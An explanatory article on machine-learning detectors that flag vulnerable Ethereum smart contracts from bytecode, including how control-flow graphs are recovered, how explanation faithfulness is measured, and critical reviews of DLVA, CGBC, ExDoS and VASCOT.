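# Machine-learning detection of smart-contract vulnerabilities from bytecode, and how far its explanations can be trusted

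## Contracts, bytecode and what an explanation should do

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger shared by a network of computers. It can hold money, and it runs whenever someone sends a transaction to its address. On Ethereum, the platform that most of the research covers, contracts hold a currency called ether and run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a simple computer that the network's machines simulate in software. Nobody can edit a contract once it is on the chain, so a programming mistake stays there along with any funds the contract controls.

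The blockchain stores only a contract's compiled bytecode. Publishing the source is voluntary, and about 77% of deployed contracts have no verified source on the public register Etherscan, according to studies cited by Wang, He and colleagues (2025) in *Building Reuse-Sensitive Control Flow Graphs (CFGs) for EVM Bytecode*. Researchers therefore train machine-learning models, called detectors, on bytecode to flag contracts that are vulnerable or that an attacker wrote to steal from others. A detector returns a verdict and perhaps a probability. That gives an auditor little to go on, so a growing number of papers pair the detector with an explainer, a method that picks out the parts of the input behind the verdict. Post-hoc explainers probe a trained detector from outside, while built-in explainers are trained together with it. With either kind, the verdict may be wrong, and the explanation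 may be wrong even when the verdict is right.

### What compiling throws away

Most developers write contracts in Solidity, a language with functions, named variables and types. Its compiler turns the source into a string of bytes, most of them instructions, which people read by short names called opcodes. Nearly every instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stack, a pile of 32-byte values, and leaves its result there. *EtherSolve* (Contro, Crosara et al., 2021) gives the example 6005600301, five bytes that put 5 on the stack, put 3 on top of it, and add the two, leaving 8. SLOAD reads a value from the contract's permanent storage and SSTORE writes one. CALL runs the code at another address and can send ether with the call.

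Compiling and deploying a contract removes much of the information in its source code. The constructor, which sets the contract up, runs once at deployment and is not part of the deployed code. Variable names are lost, and so are types, since an address and an amount of money are both 32-byte words on the stack. Function names survive only as hashes. A caller sends the hash of the function it wants, and code at the start of the contract, called the dispatcher, compares it with its list of hashes and jumps to the right place. The bytecode has no explicit functions, because the EVM has no opcode for calling an internal function or returning from one. Instead, the compiled code puts a return address on the stack and jumps. The compiler also produces a file listing the callable functions and their parameter types, but the blockchain does not store it.

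The compiler makes bytecode harder to read in two more ways. It appends metadata, including its own version number, which a naive parser can mistake for code. It also keeps a single copy of a snippet that several unrelated functions need and has them all jump to it, because deployment costs rise with size and the EVM caps a contract at 24,576 bytes.

### A withdrawal that pays too early

A contract that holds ether for its users might have a withdrawal function that looks up the caller's recorded balance, sends that much ether, and then sets the record to zero. Solidity's *Security Considerations*, a chapter of the language's documentation, shows a function of this kind and warns that it contains a bug. Sending ether to an address can run code, because the recipient may itself be a contract, and that code runs before the balance is set to zero. If the code calls the withdrawal function again,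 the function reads the old balance and sends the ether a second time. This flaw is called reentrancy. In opcodes, the CALL that sends the ether comes before the SSTORE that resets the balance.

The cure is to change the order: check first, update the record next, and pay last. The documentation calls this the checks-effects-interactions pattern.

Reentrancy became famous on 17 June 2016, when an attacker drained the DAO, an investment fund in the form of a contract. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), a notice on Ethereum's official blog, Vitalik Buterin described how the attacker called the fund's split function from inside itself to collect ether many times in a single transaction. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), a Hacking Distributed blog post from the same day, estimated the loss at more than two million ether, then worth about $40 million, and noted that an audit of the EVM had already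 identified the problem. Later estimates differ. Balci, Aydede and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Transformer-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Scan*, give about $60 million, and Wang and colleagues give $150 million.

Attackers still exploit this flaw. OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026), an entry in the software-security organisation's current list of the top ten contract risks, describes how the trading platform GMX lost $42 million to it in July 2025 through an unaudited patch from 2022. The entry also lists variants in which the recipient calls back into a different function, a different contract, or a function that only reads the stale record. The bank's early payment is the simplest form of reentrancy, and a detector that has learned only this form has not learned to detect reentrancy in general.

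### Counts, sequences and graphs

Bytecode must be converted into numbers before a detector can process it, and the form chosen limits what the detector can learn and what any explainer can later point to. The table shows the three opcodes that matter in the bank's withdrawal function, in their faulty and corrected orders.

| Form of the input | Pays first (faulty) | Writes first (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
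| Opcode counts | SLOAD 1, CALL 1, SSTORE 1 | SLOAD 1, CALL 1, SSTORE 1 |
| Opcode sequence | SLOAD, CALL, SSTORE | SLOAD, SSTORE, CALL |
| Control-flow graph | a path leads from the CALL to the SSTORE | no path leads from the CALL to the SSTORE |

The two versions have identical opcode counts. Real compiled code would differ in a few instructions that rearrange the stack, but those differences are not the flaw. A detector trained on counts can still score well if vulnerable contracts share other features, such as the opcodes of an old compiler, and then any accurate explanation of its predictions will list those features. Counting pairs of neighbouring opcodes, as an earlier system called ContractWard does, captures a little of the order. It does not help much with this flaw, because compiled code normally has other instructions between the CALL and the SSTORE, such as the check that the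 payment went through.

The opcode sequence preserves the order of the bytes in the file, which can differ from the order of execution because the code contains jumps. An SSTORE listed after a CALL may belong to a different function, and a shared snippet can be far from all the functions that use it.

A control-flow graph (CFG) represents the flaw most directly. Its nodes are basic blocks, straight runs of instructions with no jump except at the end, and its edges are the possible moves between blocks. In the bank's faulty function, the block containing the CALL ends by testing whether the payment succeeded, and one of its two outgoing edges leads to the block containing the SSTORE. A graph neural network (GNN), the usual model for such input, passes information along the edges and then pools the results into one verdict, so it can in principle detect that connection.

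### Why the graph is a reconstruction

EVM bytecode doesn't list its control-flow edges, so an analysis tool has to work them out. In Java bytecode, a jump instruction includes its destination, as Albert, Correas and colleagues (2020) note in *Analyzing Smart Contracts*. The EVM's JUMP instead takes its destination from the top of the stack, where earlier code has left it. When a PUSH comes directly before the JUMP, the tool can read the address from the PUSH. Contro and colleagues call all other jumps orphan jumps. These are very common because every return from an internal function is one.

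*ByteSpector* (Cassez, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a fifteen-byte program that uses the same routine twice. The program first puts the address 5 on the stack and jumps to the routine, at address 13. The routine only jumps to whatever address is on top of the stack, so execution returns to 5. The program then puts 11 on the stack and jumps to 13 again, and this time the routine jumps to 11, where the program stops. The routine's single JUMP instruction therefore has two destinations. If a tool draws the routine as one node, that node has two outgoing edges, and the graph contains a loop that the program can never repeat. If the tool draws the routine twice, once for each use, the loop disappears and the graph has five nodes instead of four.

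A tool must simulate the stack to know what is on it. EtherSolve, the tool of Contro and colleagues, goes through the code tracking only the values that could be jump addresses and marks everything else as unknown. Other tools use other shortcuts and produce different graphs. On the same sample of 1,000 contracts, EtherSolve and an older framework called Vandal both found about 302 blocks per contract on average, but Vandal connected them with 494 edges and EtherSolve with 362. Contro and colleagues suspect that Vandal links a jump it cannot resolve to every possible target. EtherSolve's graphs also contain surplus paths. Wang and colleagues counted nearly thirty times as many paths in them as in the graphs of their own tool, Esuer, which copies a shared block whenever two callers leave different return addresses on the stack.

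Tools can also miss edges. *eThor* (2020), which presents an analyser with a soundness proof, finds this weakness in Securify, then a leading tool. A sound graph contains every path the program can take. Even Esuer, the best of the seven tools in the comparison, falls slightly short of this. Wang and colleagues extracted 950,221 distinct execution traces from the past transactions of 10,000 popular contracts, and 138 of these traces do not appear in Esuer's graphs. All 138 come from two contracts that keep a jump address in memory, which Esuer does not follow.

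In the withdrawal function, a surplus edge can create a false path from a CALL to an SSTORE in a contract that updates its storage before paying, and a missing edge can remove the real path from a vulnerable contract. Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect by running two reentrancy checks, one built on Esuer and one on EtherSolve, on 50 contracts with artificially injected flaws. Both checks found every injected case, but 99.4% of the Esuer check's warnings were correct, compared with 84.3% of the EtherSolve check's. They credit Esuer's cleaner graph, though other differences between the checks may explain part of the gap. A learned detector inherits the same errors without any sign of them, and an explainer that highlights nodes and edges can highlight only those that the recovery tool produced.

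### Warnings that come with a rule

Rule-based analysers are older than learned detectors and still widely used. Slither works on Solidity source. Mythril works on bytecode by symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and explores the paths they could lead to. Each warning from such a tool comes from a rule that a person wrote. EtherSolve's reentrancy check, for example, flags any path on which an SSTORE follows a CALL, provided the tool cannot determine in advance who receives the money. An auditor can read that rule, check the flagged code and disagree with the warning. A contract can protect itself with a lock that it sets on entry and releases on exit, and releasing an ordinary lock is itself an SSTORE after the CALL, so a rule that checks only the order can flag a safe function.

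A clear rule does not make a tool accurate, either. In the test with injected flaws, Mythril found 24% of the reentrancy cases, and 42% of its warnings were correct. It is also slow. Contro and colleagues allowed ten minutes per contract, and Mythril returned output for 997 of 1,000, though that output averaged four nodes. Wang and colleagues allowed two minutes, on larger and newer contracts, and it finished about 5% of them. A trained detector is fast and may pick up patterns that nobody has written a rule for. But it stores what it has learned as numerical weights, not as rules an auditor could read and dispute, so an explainer has to reconstruct the reason for each warning afterwards.

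### Faithful, stable, useful

Two kinds of explanation are common. An attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the verdict. A counterfactual explanation names a small change that would reverse the verdict, which for the bank would ideally be moving the SSTORE before the CALL. Either kind is *faithful* if it reflects what the detector actually relied on, which Rizzo's *Reconciling Theory and Practice in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes as being truthful to the model's actual reasoning. It is *stable* if it stays much the same for near-identical contracts and for retrained copies of the detector. It is *useful* if it helps an auditor judge the warning correctly or find the flaw faster.

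A detector can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose that most of the vulnerable contracts in a training set were compiled with one old version of the compiler, and that the detector learned to recognise the version number in the metadata at the end of the bytecode. It would correctly flag the bank's contract, but for a reason unrelated to the withdrawal function.

If the detector relies on metadata, an explainer that highlights the metadata is perfectly faithful. It doesn't help an auditor find the flaw, although the detector's developer would learn something important from it. An explainer that highlights the CALL and the SSTORE leads the auditor straight to the bug, but it misrepresents what the detector relied on. Being useful but unfaithful is the combination most likely to do harm, because everyone involved comes away trusting the detector more than they should. When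 the same flaw appears in a contract from a newer compiler, the detector misses it, and the earlier explanations gave no hint that it would.

Stability is the easiest of these qualities to achieve without explaining anything. An explainer that always marks the opening instructions, which are the same in most Solidity contracts, is stable but uninformative. Explanations can be unstable because the detector itself has changed. Retraining it from a different random starting point may produce a copy that relies on the order of CALL and SSTORE where the old one relied on the compiler version. Faithful explanations of the two copies must then differ. An auditor would be right to find this disturbing, but the remedy is to fix the training data.

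### Measuring an explanation

Researchers can't look up what a neural network relied on, so they test whether an explanation is faithful by deleting parts of the input and rerunning the detector. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of cases in which the part highlighted by the explanation gets the same verdict on its own. If a detector flags 100 contracts and still flags 80 of them after everything outside the highlighted blocks is deleted, PS is 80%. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the highlighted part is removed. If 30 of the same 100 original contracts lose their flag when only the highlighted blocks are deleted, PN is 30%.

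A gap between the two figures need not mean that the explainer is wrong. If a contract contains two faulty withdrawal functions and the explainer marks one, the marked function is sufficient for a warning but not necessary, because the other function still triggers the warning when the marked one is removed. If a detector reacts only to a CALL and an SSTORE together and the explainer marks just the CALL, the CALL is necessary but not sufficient, because removing it cancels the warning but the CALL alone does not produce one.

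An explainer that highlights the entire contract gets a PS of 100% by definition, and probably a high PN too, since a detector is unlikely to flag an empty graph. Both scores therefore mean little unless they are reported with the size of the highlighted part. A harder problem is that a contract with a third of its blocks missing looks unlike anything a compiler would produce. The detector was most likely never trained on such inputs, so its verdict may flip because the input is unusual, regardless of what the missing blocks contained. High PS and PN are therefore evidence that an explanation is faithful, but not proof.

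Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely an explanation agrees with human experts. Experts mark the graph nodes that make up the flaw, the explainer highlights the nodes it considers important, and IoU is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the experts mark ten nodes, the explainer highlights ten, and five are shared, the two sets cover fifteen nodes and IoU is 5/15, or 33%. That score makes the explanation look worse than it is, since half of the highlighted nodes were right and the explainer found half of the marked ones. IoU understates an explanation's quality even more when the flaw is small. If the experts mark only the two blocks with the CALL and the SSTORE, and the explainer highlights ten blocks including both, IoU drops to 2/10, or 20%, although an auditor who looked through those ten blocks would have found the bug.

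IoU also does not measure faithfulness. In the compiler-version example, an explainer that marked the CALL and the SSTORE would score 100% even though the detector relied on the metadata, and one that correctly marked the metadata would score zero. A low IoU can therefore mean either that the explainer picked the wrong nodes or that it picked the nodes the detector used, but the detector never learned the flaw.

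## A graph detector taught by a source-code analyser: DLVA

A detector can learn only the flaws marked in its training labels, and such labels are scarce for bytecode. In *Smart Learning to Find Dumb Contracts (Extended Version)*, Abdelaziz and Hobor (2023) used a solution that is now common. They labelled contracts that have public source code with Slither, a rule-based analyser for Solidity source, and then trained neural networks to predict those labels from the bytecode alone. They presented the resulting detector, the Deep Learning Vulnerability Analyzer (DLVA), at the 2023 USENIX Security conference. DLVA remains a good reference point despite newer detectors, because Abdelaziz and Hobor published raw counts for every flaw, which readers can use to work out what the networks learned.

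### From 51.9 million contracts to 120,183

Most contracts on Ethereum are copies. In October 2022 Abdelaziz and Hobor downloaded the bytecode of 51,913,308 contracts from Google's public copy of the blockchain, and only 368,438 of them, about one in 141, were distinct. If they had left the duplicates in, a random split would have put copies of the same contract in both the training and test sets, and a detector that had memorised its training set would have scored almost perfectly.

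Etherscan had source code for 120,365 of the distinct contracts, or 32.6%. The share was similar, about 30%, among the roughly 12,000 contracts that held at least one ether.

Slither took 13.6 days on one processor core to label the contracts that had source code. It can detect 74 kinds of problem, and Abdelaziz and Hobor kept the 29 that turned up at least 200 times. Slither rates eight of these as high severity, including reentrancy that involves ether and functions that let anybody destroy the contract. Others are closer to bad style, such as shadowing-local, the most frequent label, which marks a local variable that shares its name with something else in the contract. Only 31.3% of the contracts had none of the 29 problems, which Abdelaziz and Hobor found troubling.

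Abdelaziz and Hobor built the control-flow graphs with EtherSolve, which failed on 182 contracts. That left 120,183, of which 113,166 had between 750 and 10,000 opcodes and 7,017 were shorter. They trained a separate network for each group because the method works better on contracts of similar length. In each group they used 60% of the contracts for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

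### From graph to verdict

DLVA first converts each basic block of the graph into 512 numbers. Abdelaziz and Hobor treat a block as a sentence whose words are instructions, and pass it to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network designed for ordinary text, which they trained on 21.9 million unlabelled blocks. Blocks with similar instructions get similar numbers. The more accurate of the encoder's two versions ran out of memory, so they used the one that needs less. It averages the representations of single instructions and neighbouring pairs, so it keeps little of the order of instructions inside a block.

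The graph network captures the order between blocks. Each of its three layers mixes a block's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after the third layer a block's description reflects code up to three edges away. In the bank's faulty withdrawal function, the SSTORE is one edge from the CALL, which is within that range.

The third layer also gives every block a single score. DLVA sorts the blocks by this score, keeps the top 100 and discards the rest. The average contract has 228 blocks, so DLVA typically discards more than half of them. The discarded blocks affect the verdict only through what they passed to neighbours that DLVA kept. Further layers condense the remaining blocks into a list of 4,128 numbers, the contract's vector. For short contracts, DLVA keeps 30 blocks and the vector has 768 numbers.

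DLVA then looks for a near-duplicate in the training set by measuring the distance between the new contract's vector and those of the training contracts. If one lies within 0.1, DLVA copies its label, or the majority label if several are equally near. Abdelaziz and Hobor call this step the Sibling Detector. It labelled 55.7% of the long test contracts, even though every contract in the collection is distinct. Developers often copy a contract and change only an initial value, which is enough to make the bytecode differ.

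Contracts without a sibling go to the Core Classifier, three ordinary network layers that turn the vector into a number between 0 and 1. Short contracts have no sibling step because their training set is small. Each flaw has its own graph network and classifier, which makes 29 pairs for long contracts and 21 for short ones, because eight flaws were too rare among the short contracts to learn. Abdelaziz and Hobor chose the design by training all 972 combinations of settings on a single flaw, then used the best one for every other flaw.

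### How well it reproduces Slither

In held-out tests, Abdelaziz and Hobor report 97.4% accuracy for long contracts with a sibling, 80.0% for those without, 87.7% for all long contracts, 97.6% for short contracts and 92.7% overall. For long contracts, accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of Slither's positives that DLVA flags and the share of the other contracts that it does not flag. A detector that never raises a warning therefore cannot score well. For short contracts, accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. The overall figure averages these two measures, giving 1,381 short test contracts as much weight as 22,634 long ones.

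The 87.7% also understates DLVA's performance because two weights are swapped. The calculation weights contracts with a sibling at 44.3% and the others at 55.7%, but the true shares are the reverse. Correcting the weights gives 89.7%.

Even a score near 90% allows many false alarms, because vulnerable contracts are rare. These are the raw counts for reentrancy involving ether, on the long test contracts.

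| Verdict from | Contracts | Labelled by Slither | Flagged by DLVA | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling Detector | 12,597 | 307 | 301 | 290 |
| Core Classifier | 10,037 | 494 | 2,779 | 413 |
| Both together | 22,634 | 801 | 3,080 | 703 |

When DLVA copies a reentrancy warning from a sibling, Slither also flags the contract 96% of the time. When the warning comes from the classifier, Slither flags the contract about one time in seven. Some of the 2,366 contracts flagged by the classifier but not by Slither may contain flaws that Slither missed, but Abdelaziz and Hobor did not check them. The sibling step mainly reduces false alarms. Run alone on all 22,634 contracts, the classifier found 702 of Slither's positives and raised 3,816 false alarms, compared with 703 and 2,377 for the full system.

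Abdelaziz and Hobor compared DLVA's classifier with ten standard learning methods, including random forests, support vector machines and gradient boosting, on the 10,037 contracts without a sibling. They tuned each of the ten separately for each of the 29 flaws. The ten methods had an average accuracy of 68.7%. The best of them, a plain neural network, reached 71.1%, and a majority vote of all ten reached 71.6%. DLVA's classifier reached 80.0% and was the most accurate on every flaw. The choice of graph network mattered less. On an easier test with artificial flaws, DLVA's network scored 99.0% on a measure of how well a model ranks vulnerable contracts above safe ones, and the best of four published alternatives scored 97.8%.

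### Against nine analysis tools

Agreement with Slither cannot show whether DLVA is better than Slither, so for a comparison with nine existing tools Abdelaziz and Hobor turned to labels from elsewhere. They used three collections:

- 900 mostly short contracts, many of them exploited in reality, with labels for reentrancy and for the flaw that destroyed a shared library of the wallet maker Parity in 2017.
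- 53 reentrant contracts from the literature, from attack reports and from blogs, alongside 420 contracts that both Slither and Mythril consider safe.
- 444 long contracts, each with one flaw inserted from a stock of 40 to 45 code snippets per type.

DLVA returned a verdict on every contract. It caught 98.7% of the flaws and raised false alarms on 0.6% of the safe contracts, for an accuracy of 99.7%. Slither had the second-highest accuracy, 97.2%, although it caught slightly more flaws (99.4%). eThor, the analyser with the soundness proof, caught every flaw but also flagged 79.8% of the safe contracts. Once its models were in memory, DLVA took 0.2 seconds per contract. Slither took 2 seconds, and Mythril and eThor took a hundred to a thousand times as long as DLVA.

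DLVA's speed is an advantage for scanning the whole chain, but its near-perfect accuracy is partly due to how the test was built. The 420 safe contracts were classed as safe partly because Slither passed them, and DLVA learned from Slither what counts as safe. The contracts that received inserted flaws had also passed five analysers, including Slither. For two of the four inserted flaws, Abdelaziz and Hobor had trained DLVA on other contracts containing snippets from the same collection. The 80.0% on unfamiliar contracts is a better guide to what the networks learned.

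Abdelaziz and Hobor left a fourth collection out of the comparison because its labels conflict. The makers of two analysers, Zeus and eThor, had both labelled its 583 contracts for reentrancy. The Zeus labels mark 21 of them as vulnerable and the eThor labels mark 184. DLVA found 9 of those 184, while two older tools, Oyente and Osiris, found 5 and 14. eThor's definition is very strict. It counts even a repaired version of the DAO contract as unsafe, although a standard public catalogue of contract weaknesses lists that version as safe. The 175 contracts DLVA missed may therefore not all be exploitable. The tools define reentrancy differently, and DLVA inherited Slither's definition.

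### What the networks learned

One of the 29 flaws, shadowing-local, is a clash of names that is invisible in bytecode because the compiler discards the names of local variables. Renaming the variable removes the flaw without changing any instructions. Yet DLVA flagged 4,599 of the 5,229 long test contracts with this label, with 2,201 false alarms among the other 17,405. It must have picked up other features of the contracts in which such clashes are common, perhaps the code of a popular template whose author happened to reuse a name.

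The same doubt applies to the label constant-function-asm. It marks functions that the developer declared as read-only but wrote partly in assembly, and that declaration is not part of the deployed code. DLVA scores 94.6% on this label, its second-highest score of the 29. Abdelaziz and Hobor also tuned the whole design on this label.

They argue that DLVA sometimes outdoes its teacher, Slither. With the sibling step they found 597 pairs of very similar contracts to which Slither had given opposite labels. They examined 71 of the pairs by hand and found the source code within each pair nearly identical. DLVA's classifier always gave both contracts in a pair the same label, and that label was correct in 39 pairs, or 55%. This is weak evidence that DLVA is more accurate than Slither. If two contracts are the same in everything that matters, Slither is right about exactly one of them, a rate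 of 50%, and 71 coin tosses would often produce 39 or more heads. The comparison does show that DLVA labels near-identical contracts more consistently than Slither does.

When Abdelaziz and Hobor ran Slither over the long contracts a second time, 1,500 labels changed, most of them from vulnerable to non-vulnerable. They estimated the resulting error at about 1.25% of contracts. Slither's rules also introduce errors. Its developers had earlier checked 50 of its reentrancy warnings by hand, and about 10% appeared to be false.

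The case for using DLVA on contracts without source assumes that if it predicts Slither's labels well where there is source, it probably does so elsewhere. That holds only if the two groups of contracts are alike, and Abdelaziz and Hobor's survey of 248,073 contracts without source gives some reason to doubt this. DLVA flagged about 6% of the surveyed contracts for at least one high-severity flaw, whereas its reentrancy networks alone flagged 13.6% of the long test contracts. Abdelaziz and Hobor do not explain the difference. The tests also do not cover contracts deployed after the autumn of 2022.

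### Labels by vote and labels by hand

Many other collections also get their labels from tools, and a common refinement is to let several tools vote. Yashavant, Kumar and Karkare (2022), in *SCRAWLD*, ran five analysers on real contracts with Solidity source and accepted a warning only if at least half of the tools able to detect that flaw reported it on the same line. For reentrancy, two of three tools had to agree. For two other flaws only two tools were available, so a single tool's warning was enough. They began with 45,622 contracts but published labels for 6,780, partly because Mythril needed more than ten gigabytes of memory. Of the published contracts, 2,688 have no label and so count as free of the flaws. They acknowledge that the vote gives the wrong label whenever most of the tools make the same mistake.

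Mi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *An Automated Vulnerability Detection Framework for Smart Contracts*, tested a bytecode detector on data sets labelled in different ways. One takes its labels from the votes of three tools, another from human experts, and a third from deliberately inserted bugs. This is a sensible precaution, because a detector that does well only on the first may have learned to imitate the tools rather than to recognise vulnerabilities.

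Checking by hand shows how much the tools get wrong. Salzano, Antenucci and colleagues (2026, *An empirical analysis of vulnerability detection tools for solidity smart contracts*) marked the vulnerable lines in 2,182 contracts. Three of them worked independently, and another person rechecked the contracts that seemed clean. They then ran 19 tools on the same contracts, and none covered every class of flaw. The best combination of three tools, which included Slither, found at most 76.78% of the marked flaws. A vote among those three would have found no more, and probably fewer, because it requires agreement.

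Voting can also miss whole types of flaw. To get a mix of flaws from a pool of about 47,000 contracts, Salzano and colleagues first listed the flaws that at least two tools had reported for each contract. The list contained no case of predictable random numbers, of attackers profiting from the order of transactions, or of shortened addresses, but they found some when they read the code. A detector trained on the vote would have learned to treat such contracts as safe. Tools can also flag far too many contracts. Salzano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nine tools flagged 97% of the same pool as vulnerable.

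### Training on labels that are partly wrong

If wrong labels are unavoidable, the training method might be able to cope with them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a two-stage method for this, called CGBC, in *Robust Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection via Contrastive Learning-Enhanced Granular-ball Training*. It works on Solidity source.

The first stage uses no labels. CGBC copies each contract, inserts code that has no significant effect into the copy, and trains the network to give the original and the copy similar vectors. Wang and colleagues took the contracts for this stage from DLVA's published data, keeping 78,211 of about 113,000 after removing invalid entries and duplicates. They also found 4,781 groups of identical contracts shared between this set and their labelled training set, and deleted them from the labelled set.

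In the second stage, CGBC groups the labelled contracts by the similarity of their vectors. It starts with all of them in one group. If the labels in a group are too mixed, it finds the two contracts furthest apart and divides the rest between them. It repeats this until nearly all the labels in each group agree or the group has at most two members. Every contract in a group then gets the group's average vector and majority label. This corrects a contract's wrong label when most of the contracts in its group have the right one.

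To test this, Wang and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives the results for reentrancy as F1 scores, which combine the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that are correct. CLEAR is an earlier detector with a similar first stage but no grouping stage, and the plain network has neither.

| Labels flipped | Plain network | CLEAR | CGBC |
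|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.0% | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 43.3% | 58.6% | 82.6% |
| 40% | 33.0% | 41.8% | 62.5% |

Grouping clearly helps against random errors, but a tool's errors are only partly random. CGBC could repair the kind of error seen in the 597 pairs with opposite labels in DLVA's data. But if Slither raises the same false alarm on every copy of a popular template, all the copies in the group have the same wrong label, and the majority vote keeps it. Randomly flipping labels does not reproduce this case. The test labels have a related problem because they come from two of the collections that Abdelaziz and Hobor assembled, in which the safe contracts are those that analysers had passed.

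### Source code as a training aid

DLVA uses source code only to obtain labels. Tian, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Source Code and Bytecode for Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, use it more fully, through cross-modal distillation. They train a teacher network on a graph of the source, then train a student network, which receives only bytecode, to produce internal numbers similar to the teacher's. They discard the teacher after training, so their detector, ExDoS, can analyse contracts without source.

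In the source graph, the nodes are variables, function calls and control structures, and the edges show the flow of control and data. The bytecode graph is an ordinary control-flow graph. In both, the network learns a weight for each node, so a few important nodes can largely determine the prediction instead of being averaged with the rest.

To tell the student which parts correspond, Tian and colleagues wrote patterns that mark matching nodes in both graphs. For reentrancy they mark the payment, the update of the balance that follows it, and the check of the balance before it. The student then learns to minimise the sum of two terms:

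L = ‖g_s − g_b‖² + average of ‖v_i − v_j‖² over all matched pairs (i, j)

Here g_s and g_b are the vectors of the whole source and bytecode graphs, and v_i and v_j are the vectors of a marked source node and its matching bytecode block. The first term makes the student's vector for the whole contract resemble the teacher's, and the second does the same for the marked places. Tian and colleagues then train the student further on ordinary labels.

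ExDoS reached F1 scores of 90.9% for reentrancy, 90.2% for reliance on block timestamps and 83.9% for infinite loops. These scores are 2.7, 3.9 and 5.1 points above the best earlier learning method for each flaw, and 6.7, 5.5 and 4.0 points above the same student trained without a teacher. The samples were small, with 273 contracts for reentrancy, 349 for timestamps and 196 for loops, and a fifth of each was used for testing. With about 55 reentrancy contracts in each test, misclassifying one more contract lowers accuracy by almost two points. Averaging over five random splits reduces the noise. But the cleaning steps that Tian and colleagues describe do not include removing near-duplicates, which made up more than half of DLVA's test set even after exact copies had been removed.

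Most of the gain seems to come from matching the whole graphs. For reentrancy, the student scored 84.1% without a teacher, 84.5% when it matched only the marked nodes, 88.3% when it matched only the whole graphs and 90.8% when it matched both. Matching only the marked nodes made almost no difference for the other two flaws either.

The patterns may be part of the reason. In the published list, the payment is represented by the bytecode block containing the opcode CALLVALUE, which reads how much ether came in with the current call and doesn't send any. Solidity's compiler places CALLVALUE at the start of functions that do not accept ether, in order to reject any that arrives. The payment in the bank's withdrawal function is a CALL. If the code follows the list, the student learned to associate the teacher's payment pattern with a routine entry check. The timestamp patterns have a similar mismatch,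 pairing the source expression for the block's number with the opcode BLOCKHASH, although the compiler translates that expression into NUMBER.

### What a faithful explanation would have to report

If DLVA flags a contract for reentrancy and the contract has a sibling, an auditor can get a completely faithful explanation without an explainer, because DLVA copied the label of one particular training contract. The source of that contract is public, since Slither needed it to produce the label. The auditor can run Slither on it, read the warning and the line it refers to, and judge whether the warning is sound and whether it also applies to the flagged contract. DLVA does not report the sibling, but this would be easy to add.

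The classifier's verdicts leave no such trail. At best, the networks have reconstructed Slither's rule, and a faithful explanation describes that rule, including its false alarms. In other cases, they have learned what tends to accompany Slither's warnings. For example, shadowing-local warnings concern variable names, which bytecode instructions don't carry, so a faithful explanation of such a verdict would highlight instructions unrelated to those names. Similarly, highlighted CALLVALUE blocks in ExDoS might accurately show what the model learned from its training patterns.

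Of the classifier's 2,779 reentrancy warnings on unfamiliar contracts, 2,366 concern contracts that Slither had passed. An explanation of one of these warnings describes either a flaw that Slither missed or a mistake by the network, and knowing that the explanation is faithful does not help the auditor tell which. When the source is public, the auditor can compare the explanation with Slither's output. Slither cannot run on the two-thirds of distinct contracts without public source, so the auditor must judge the explanation from the bytecode.

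## Sequence detectors tested on newer contracts: VASCOT

Abdelaziz and Hobor drew DLVA's training and test contracts at random from one pool, so both groups came from the same years. An auditor, though, usually runs a detector on contracts written after its training. In January 2026, Balci and colleagues recreated that situation by training two detectors on contracts deployed before 2018 and testing them on contracts from 2022. The better of the two, their own VASCOT, gave the right verdict on 64% of the newer contracts, compared with the 63% it would have gotten right by answering "safe" every time.

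Both detectors do without a control-flow graph. They read bytecode as one long sequence, much as a language model reads text.

### Bytecode as a sequence of tokens

A sequence detector first divides the bytecode into tokens, the units it treats as words. VASCOT's tokens are single bytes in hexadecimal notation, and many recent contracts begin with the tokens 60 80 60 40 52. This sequence pushes the numbers 128 (80 in hexadecimal) and 64 (40) onto the stack, then stores 128 in memory at position 64. Three of the five tokens are instructions and two are numbers, which can be told apart only by context. Here 40 is a number, but as an instruction it would be BLOCKHASH.

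An embedding layer replaces each token with a vector, a list of 128 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that tokens with similar roles end up with similar vectors. VASCOT then adds information about each token's position, because the next step, self-attention, does not account for order by itself.

Self-attention mixes the vectors so that each one comes to reflect the rest of the sequence. The model multiplies token i's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then calculates the weight that token i gives to every token j, and uses the weights to build a new vector for token i:

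a_ij = softmax(q_i · k_j / √d), taken over all j

new vector of i = sum over all j of a_ij · v_j

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In a reentrancy detector, the query of an SSTORE might match the keys of earlier CALLs, and the SSTORE's new vector would then record that a payment came first. VASCOT computes attention four times in parallel with different matrices. A pooling layer then gives each position a weight and adds the weighted vectors into one, from which the final layers calculate the probability of a flaw.

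Each of the four copies computes more than four million weights for 2,048 tokens, and doubling the length would quadruple that. VASCOT therefore reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time. It covers a longer contract with windows that overlap by 512 tokens, so a contract of 6,000 tokens needs four windows. It then combines the results into one verdict, but Balci and colleagues do not specify how. Self-attention can connect two tokens only if they share a window. Tokens up to 512 places apart always do, tokens further apart may not, and tokens more than 2,048 apart never do.

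### Two earlier sequence detectors

In *Towards Safer Smart Contracts*, Tann, Sen Gupta and colleagues (2018) used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads tokens in order and updates a running memory at each step. They gave it opcodes and took the labels from MAIAN, a symbolic analyser. The LSTM was 99.57% accurate on 120,000 test contracts, but 118,272 of these were labelled safe, so labelling every contract safe would have scored 98.56%. Its F1 score of 86.04% is more informative. The LSTM found 89.9% of the 1,728 flawed contracts, and 82.5% of its warnings were correct.

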